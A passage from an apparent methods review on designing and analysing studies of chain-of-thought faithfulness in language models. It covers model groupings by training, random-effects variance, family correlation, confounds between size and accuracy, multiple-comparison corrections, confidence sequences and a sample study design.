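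| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 0.3% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1% | 8.8% |

The groups are not reliable enough to support a conclusion about training. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that xAI has not disclosed whether Grok-4's reasoning mode involved reinforcement learning, and that they classified it by its behaviour. The argument is therefore circular, because Grok-4's low necessity helped put it in the group whose low necessity they then report. Young's study of hints lists both GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 as trained with reinforcement learning, which, if correct, would make GPT-OSS-120B a counterexample.

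The two R1 models may also be in the wrong group. Their sizes match the versions that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on text generated by R1, without reinforcement learning. If they are those versions, they are evidence that fine-tuning on reasoning text is associated with high necessity, and o4-mini is the only model left in the group.

The figures for o4-mini also look odd. Sentiment questions have two possible answers, so even a guess should match the original answer about half the time. Yet o4-mini gave the same answer in 1.6% of cases when it received only one sentence of its reasoning. Shuffling the sentences, which removes no information, changed the answer in 91% of cases. Altered reasoning may often have led to an unusable reply, which would count as a changed answer.

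Even with better groups, necessity and the RFEval score could disagree, because they measure different reactions. The same model can lack a number it needs when a calculation is removed, but silently repair an injected error because the rest of the problem is intact. That model will have high necessity and a low RFEval score.

The R1 models probably show that the choice of measure alone can make the same model look faithful or unfaithful. If both papers tested the same 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions, these models have a necessity of 91% and 93% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but score only 33% and 31% on RFEval's mathematics problems, 70% of which come from GSM8K.

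Xin's test of edited box arrangements found a third result, with post-training making little difference in Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters. Han and colleagues' comparison has the best design for isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, and Basu and Chakraborty's group averages give little reason to doubt the drop Han and colleagues found. But the score that dropped combines consistency with susceptibility to a planted error. Removing sentences from the reasoning of each MiMo and Olmo version would show whether reinforcement learning also changes how much these models depend on their written steps.

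## Designing a study that reaches beyond its own models

Most of the studies above tested a few models on many prompts. Han and colleagues scored thousands of cases per model but could follow reinforcement learning in only two model families. Researchers who want to draw a conclusion about other models should first decide which population of models they mean. Trott defines a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and any of these can vary within a population. Among Pythia models with 410 million parameters and any seed, only the starting weights vary. Among openly released chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all three vary, so a claim about that population needs a sample of models that differ in all three.

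### Treating a sample as the whole population

Psycholinguists faced this problem when generalising from samples of words. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Coleman devised and Clark took up in 1973. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that the nouns are significantly easier. A second experimenter picks other words and finds that the verbs are easier. Both results will replicate with new people if the words stay the same, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general. Clark called the mistake of generalising from such results the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

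Treating a sample of words as if it were the whole language can produce many false findings. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which some standard tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended in extreme cases. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni later extended the argument from words to other things that an experiment samples or holds constant, such as its task and instructions.

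Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appears in a list of 20 words. It was right for 48.2% of 500 lists when the question came before the list, and for 76.2% when the list came first. The usual margin of error for 500 lists is about 4 points either way, but it covers only the choice of lists, not the wording. Similarly, the margin of error in most faithfulness studies covers the choice of prompts but not the choice of models.

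### What each extra model, task and prompt adds

Suppose a researcher tests $M$ models on $T$ tasks, with $n$ prompts for each combination, and averages all the faithfulness scores. If the models, tasks and prompts are random samples from their populations, the variance of that average is

$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{MT}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{MTn}$$

Here $\sigma_M$ is the standard deviation of faithfulness between models, $\sigma_T$ between tasks, and $\sigma_P$ between prompts within one model and task. The interaction $\sigma_{MT}$ measures how far a model's score on a task departs from what the model's average and the task's average predict. The standard error is the square root of the total. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer formula of the same kind,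 with terms for prompt wording and for the language models that act as judges.

As an invented example, let the four standard deviations be 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50. (A pass-or-fail test has a standard deviation of 0.50 when half of the prompts pass.) Three models, two tasks and 1,000 prompts per combination give

$$\frac{0.0225}{3}+\frac{0.01}{2}+\frac{0.01}{6}+\frac{0.25}{6000}=0.0142$$

and a standard error of 0.119. A researcher who counted only the last term would report 0.006, about a twentieth of the right figure.

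| Models | Tasks | Prompts per combination | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 600 | 0.121 |
| 12 | 7 | 100 | 8,400 | 0.059 |
| 12 | 7 | 10 | 840 | 0.061 |

The last design uses about a seventh as many prompts as the first and has half the standard error. With three models and two tasks, the standard error would still be 0.119 even with unlimited prompts.

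The terms to include in the standard error depend on the scope of the claim. If the claim covers other models but only the two tested tasks, the task term drops out and the first design's standard error falls to 0.096. If it covers only the three tested models on the two tested tasks, the correct standard error is 0.006.

When a study compares two particular models, the model-by-task interaction matters most. If both models see the same tasks, the variance of the difference between them is $2\sigma_{MT}^2/T+2\sigma_P^2/(Tn)$. With two tasks and 1,000 prompts each, the standard error is 0.10, so the choice of tasks could easily produce a gap of 0.15. With seven tasks and 100 prompts each, the standard error is 0.06.

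Interactions of this kind can be large. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) analysed the accuracy of seven models in dozens of languages. Differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance on language-understanding tasks, but on reasoning tasks the largest share, 46.3%, came from the interaction between model and benchmark. The same interaction made up 58.8% of the random variance in the safety scores studied in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). Faithfulness scores may behave differently, so a researcher should estimate the interaction for them directly.

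If a language model judges the outputs, the choice of judge adds further sources of variance. When Messing examined 141 items from a safety benchmark with three judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only more judges, not more items, reduce the error that comes from judges favouring different systems. Young's classifiers ranked the same models differently, so studies of hint acknowledgement need several judges.

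### Models from the same family

The formula assumes that the models are independent, which models from one family are not. If each family contributes $m$ models whose faithfulness correlates at $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Twelve models in four families of three, with a correlation of 0.6 within each family, count as 12 / 2.2, or about 5.5 independent models. Replacing 12 with 5.5 in the first term of the variance formula raises the standard error of the third design in the table from 0.059 to 0.076. Adding more models from the same families helps only a little. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models from one family would count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

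Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) found in *PhyloLM* that related models tend to have similar benchmark scores. They gave models the same cut-off passages of mathematics or code and measured how often two models continued a passage with the same few characters. Grouping the models by this similarity largely recovered the known families. They then predicted each model's scores on six benchmarks from its similarity to other models, leaving out its whole family because including relatives would have made the task too easy. Predicted and actual scores still correlated at 0.68 on average.

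Part of this correlation may come from ability rather than shared origins, since two good models may continue a piece of mathematics the same way because both get it right. The benchmarks also measure accuracy, so the study doesn't show how similar related models are in faithfulness. But it suggests that different families aren't fully independent. OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model come from three developers, yet they appeared close together, and all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.

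### Size trends in three or five models

A claim about model size often depends on a few models whose scores rise in order of size. If size has no effect and no scores are tied, every order is equally likely. Three models have six possible orders, so the probability of a perfect rise is 1/6. For five models, it is 1/120. These probabilities double to 1/3 and 1/60 if the researcher would also have reported a perfect fall. The order of three models' scores therefore can't be significant at the usual 5% level.

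Trying more measures makes it more likely that one will show a trend by chance. A researcher who applies ten unrelated measures to the same three models has an 84% probability of finding a perfect rise on at least one of them by chance. A trend that also appears in other model families is much better evidence. The probability that three independent families, with three sizes each, would all show a perfect rise by chance is 1/216. Testing the same three models on more tasks doesn't strengthen the evidence in this way, because whatever sets one model apart can affect all its scores.

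### When models can be a random effect

To generalise to untested models, the analyst treats the tested ones as a random effect and uses them to estimate $\sigma_M$, the standard deviation of true scores across models. That estimate is imprecise when there are few models. If it is 0.15 and true scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is 0.11 to 0.25 with twelve independent models. With three, it is 0.08 to 0.94, and scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation as high as 0.94. Adding prompts makes each model's score more precise but hardly narrows this interval.

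*Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested six models, has the same problem. It reports a generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliably average scores distinguish the models. The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Dropping one benchmark raised it to 0.58, and undoing the paper's exclusions lowered it to 0. Six models were too few to settle whether the scores were reliable. No single number of models is always enough, but three are too few for a random effect, and a dozen from different families are a reasonable start.

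Treating models as fixed is legitimate if the claim covers only those models. Messing treats judges as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to others. Training runs can be treated as random even when the methods being compared are fixed. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) compares training methods across many configurations, because exactly reproducing one run supports only a conclusion about that run.

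Mixed models, which combine fixed and random effects, can easily be made too complex for the data. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reanalysed an experiment with 56 people and 32 items. The largest possible model needed 72 numbers to describe its random effects, but three variances and one correlation were enough. Bates and colleagues treat an estimated variance of zero, or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, as a warning sign, although neither appeared here. They recommend removing terms that the data don't support, starting with the most complex interactions.

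They add that removing a term does not show that its true value is zero. This matters in a study of four language models, where the estimated variance between models could be zero by chance. Dropping the term would then bring back Clark's fallacy, because the analysis would treat the four models as if they represented all models.

### What to do with too few models

A study that can't estimate the variation between models can still report a result and interval for each model. "The effect appeared in three of four models" is a modest claim, but other researchers can add results from their own models to it, which they can't do with a single average.

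Comparing matched pairs of models makes better use of a small sample. If two models differ only in post-training, comparing them isolates its effect from everything else they share, including the large variation between model families. Comparing successive stages of one model's training does the same, as in Han and colleagues' study of MiMo and Olmo. Each pair still counts as only one observation of the effect, so two pairs that agree can't show how much the effect would vary across ten.

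Researchers can also check whether one model family is responsible for a result by repeating the analysis without each family in turn. Siegel and colleagues' sample includes many Qwen models, so the analysis without Qwen would be the most informative. A stricter test is to predict the score of a model from an untested family, publish the prediction with a range, and only then run the model. The prediction should be closer to the result than a simple guess, such as the average score of the models already tested.

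### Size, training and capability

To decide what to adjust for in a study of model size, it helps to write down the possible causal paths, where an arrow means that changing the first thing would change the second:

- size → capability → faithfulness
- size → faithfulness
- training → capability → faithfulness
- training → faithfulness
- size ← developer's budget → training

The last path is a confound. If developers with more money build larger models and also train them better, size and faithfulness will rise together even if size has no effect. Comparing models of different sizes from one family, all trained with the same recipe, removes most of this confound. Capability, by contrast, is one of the ways size can affect faithfulness.

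In an invented example, each doubling of model size raises faithfulness by 1 point directly and also raises accuracy by 4 points. Each point of accuracy raises faithfulness by half a point, so the total effect of a doubling on faithfulness is 4 × 0.5 + 1, or 3 points. An analysis that holds accuracy constant would report only the direct effect of 1 point, which is correct but leaves out the 2 points that come through accuracy.

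Holding accuracy constant can also create a false result. Suppose better training data adds 8 points to accuracy and directly adds 3 points to faithfulness, while two doublings of model size add the same 8 points to accuracy and directly add 2 points to faithfulness. A small model with better data is then as accurate as a model four times its size with ordinary data, but 1 point more faithful. Comparing these equally accurate models makes size appear to reduce faithfulness, even though it increases faithfulness in this example. To avoid this error, the analysis would also have to adjust for training data quality, which developers rarely disclose.

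| Question | Should the analysis hold accuracy constant? |
|---|---|
| Does size affect faithfulness by any path? | No, because accuracy is part of the effect. |
| Does size affect faithfulness apart from accuracy? | Yes, but it must also adjust for anything else that affects both accuracy and faithfulness. |
| Does reinforcement learning affect faithfulness? | It should hold constant accuracy before the training, but not after it. |
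| Does accuracy affect faithfulness? | No, because accuracy is the cause under study. It should adjust for size, training and task. |

Accuracy is a confound in the third question if developers choose their most accurate models for reinforcement learning. Accuracy after training is partly a result of the training, so controlling for it would remove part of the training's effect. For the last question, the analysis has to compare models within each task, because pooling easy and hard tasks can reverse the relationship.

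Accuracy can also change a faithfulness score without changing faithfulness. For example, a very accurate model must usually give the same answer with and without written reasoning. Adjusting for accuracy would remove this distortion, but it would also remove any real effect that passes through accuracy, so it is better to choose a measure that accuracy distorts less.

### Related prompts and repeated comparisons

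Prompts can be related in the same way as models. For example, Young asked every question with five different hints, and a model's results for the five versions are likely to be similar. Clustered standard errors, which Evan Miller proposed for language-model evaluations in 2024, account for this by adding the covariance between results in the same group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found in simulations that clustered standard errors were 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as ordinary ones. Miller had found ratios of up to 3 on real benchmarks.

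Miller also recommends pairing, which means giving two models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Mandujano Reyes extends both ideas to any number of models with this mixed model:

$$\text{score}=\text{overall average}+\text{model}+\text{group}+\text{question}+\text{noise}$$

The analysis treats the AI model as a fixed effect, and the question and its group, such as its subject, as random effects. Mandujano Reyes applied this approach to six models that had answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject alone, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 0.0130, because the analysis could then compare the models on the same question. Since the models are fixed effects, the conclusions extend to new questions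 but not to new models.

The six models form 15 pairs. Paired tests found a significant difference in five, but only three remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Two of those three were also significant in the mixed-effects model, while the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Whether a researcher could claim a difference for that pair would depend on which of the two reasonable analyses they chose.

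Without a correction for multiple tests, false findings soon become common. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, at least one of the six pairs appeared to differ in 19% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4%. A faithfulness study that also tries several measures, tasks and ways of removing text can easily involve dozens of tests.

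No correction works if nobody knows how many analyses the researcher tried. Messing cites a study of research that uses language models to label data, in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, the researcher publishes a dated plan specifying the population, main measure, main comparison, rules for excluding cases and when data collection will stop. The researcher can still report other analyses if they are labelled as exploratory.

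### Intervals for searches that change as they run

Circuit researchers rarely follow a fixed plan for collecting data. They check results as they arrive, look for failures and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, and repeated checks make it more likely that a good result will appear by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value, however often researchers check.

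The simplest confidence sequence is much wider than a basic fixed-sample interval. For scores between 0 and 1 and a sample of 1,000, it extends 0.095 either way, compared with 0.043 for the interval. A second version narrows faster when scores vary little. Asiaee applied both versions to the IOI task in GPT-2 small, measuring how much of the model's performance returned when the activity of selected attention heads was restored. After 2,000 samples, the simplest version extended about 0.070 either way and the second about 0.005. With the second, 102 samples were enough to conclude that a set of 13 heads restored at least 90% of the performance on average, compared with 1,875 samples with the simplest.

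The method also lets a researcher focus on interventions where failures are likely. If they test one kind of intervention four times as often as it occurs in the target population, each of those results gets a quarter of the usual weight, so the average still describes the target population. This can find failures sooner, but it does not always save time. In one of Asiaee's experiments with an image classifier, it raised the sample needed to confirm high faithfulness from 64 to 131.

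Asiaee's intervals cover new inputs and interventions for one network, so they cannot show whether the circuit exists in another. They also don't cover uncertainty in the search for the circuit, which researchers can check by repeating the search on bootstrap samples. When a researcher picks the best of many circuits, the intervals need a correction for the number of candidates.

### A design for one question

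Suppose a small research group wants to know whether larger models' answers depend less on their written reasoning. The group wants its findings to cover openly released model families with at least two sizes, and multi-step problems that a program can check. It chooses eight families from eight developers and takes two models from each, with the same post-training but one at least four times as large as the other. It picks seven tasks, such as long addition, date calculations and tracking objects that swap places. It uses a pilot to set the difficulty so that every model solves at least 80% of the problems when it writes out its reasoning.

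Each model then solves the same 50 problems per task, split among three wordings of the instructions in the same way for every model. The group cuts off the model's reasoning halfway and lets the model continue twice, once from the original text and once after changing the last intermediate value. It measures how often the model reaches the correct answer from the original text and how often the model reaches the answer that follows from the changed value. The loss is the first rate minus the second, and a larger loss means that the model relies less on the written step.

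For example, a small model might reach the correct answer on 85% of problems and follow the changed value on 80%, a loss of 5 points. If the larger model scores 98% and 73%, its loss is 25 points, so it relies less on its reasoning. Both models carry out the same remaining steps in both versions, so a weak model's mistakes should lower both rates. The group keeps problems where the reasoning has already gone wrong and counts them as failures in both versions, to avoid selecting cases by correctness. It also counts how often a model points out the changed value, because a model that does so has not ignored its reasoning.

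The study needs 5,600 combinations of model and problem and 16,800 pieces of generated text. Xin's box-swapping study ran 24 models on about 43,000 edited problems. Suppose the difference in loss between large and small models has a standard deviation of 0.08 between families, 0.05 between tasks, 0.10 for their interaction and 0.50 for individual problems. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.039, and the 95% interval extends about 0.09 either way. The study would probably detect a 15-point difference but miss a 5-point one.

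Using 100 problems per task instead of 50 would lower the standard error only to 0.038. Dividing the same 5,600 combinations among four families, with 100 problems per task, would widen the interval to about ±0.16. The pilot can test the assumption about individual problems, but it would need several families to test the more important assumption about variation between families.

The main analysis is a mixed model of the differences in loss, with random effects for family and task. It does not adjust for accuracy, because the question is about the total effect of size. The group also publishes all eight family averages. If size made no difference, the probability that all eight would point in the same direction is 1/128. The group registers the plan before the main study, tests seven families, and publishes a prediction for the eighth before testing it.

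A smaller comparison can separate the effect of size from that of accuracy. AI2 releases versions of its OLMo models saved during training, so the group can look for an early version of a larger model that solves as many problems as the finished smaller one. If the larger model still has a greater loss, its accuracy can't be the reason. However, the two models have had different amounts of training, and testing one family can't show whether the result holds for others.

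If the main interval lies entirely above zero, the group can conclude that larger models in such families rely less on their written reasoning, on average, for problems that the smaller models can usually solve. This conclusion doesn't cover problems that only the larger models can solve. If the interval includes zero and the effect clearly differs in direction between families, the group should report that the effect depends on the family and give the result for each one.
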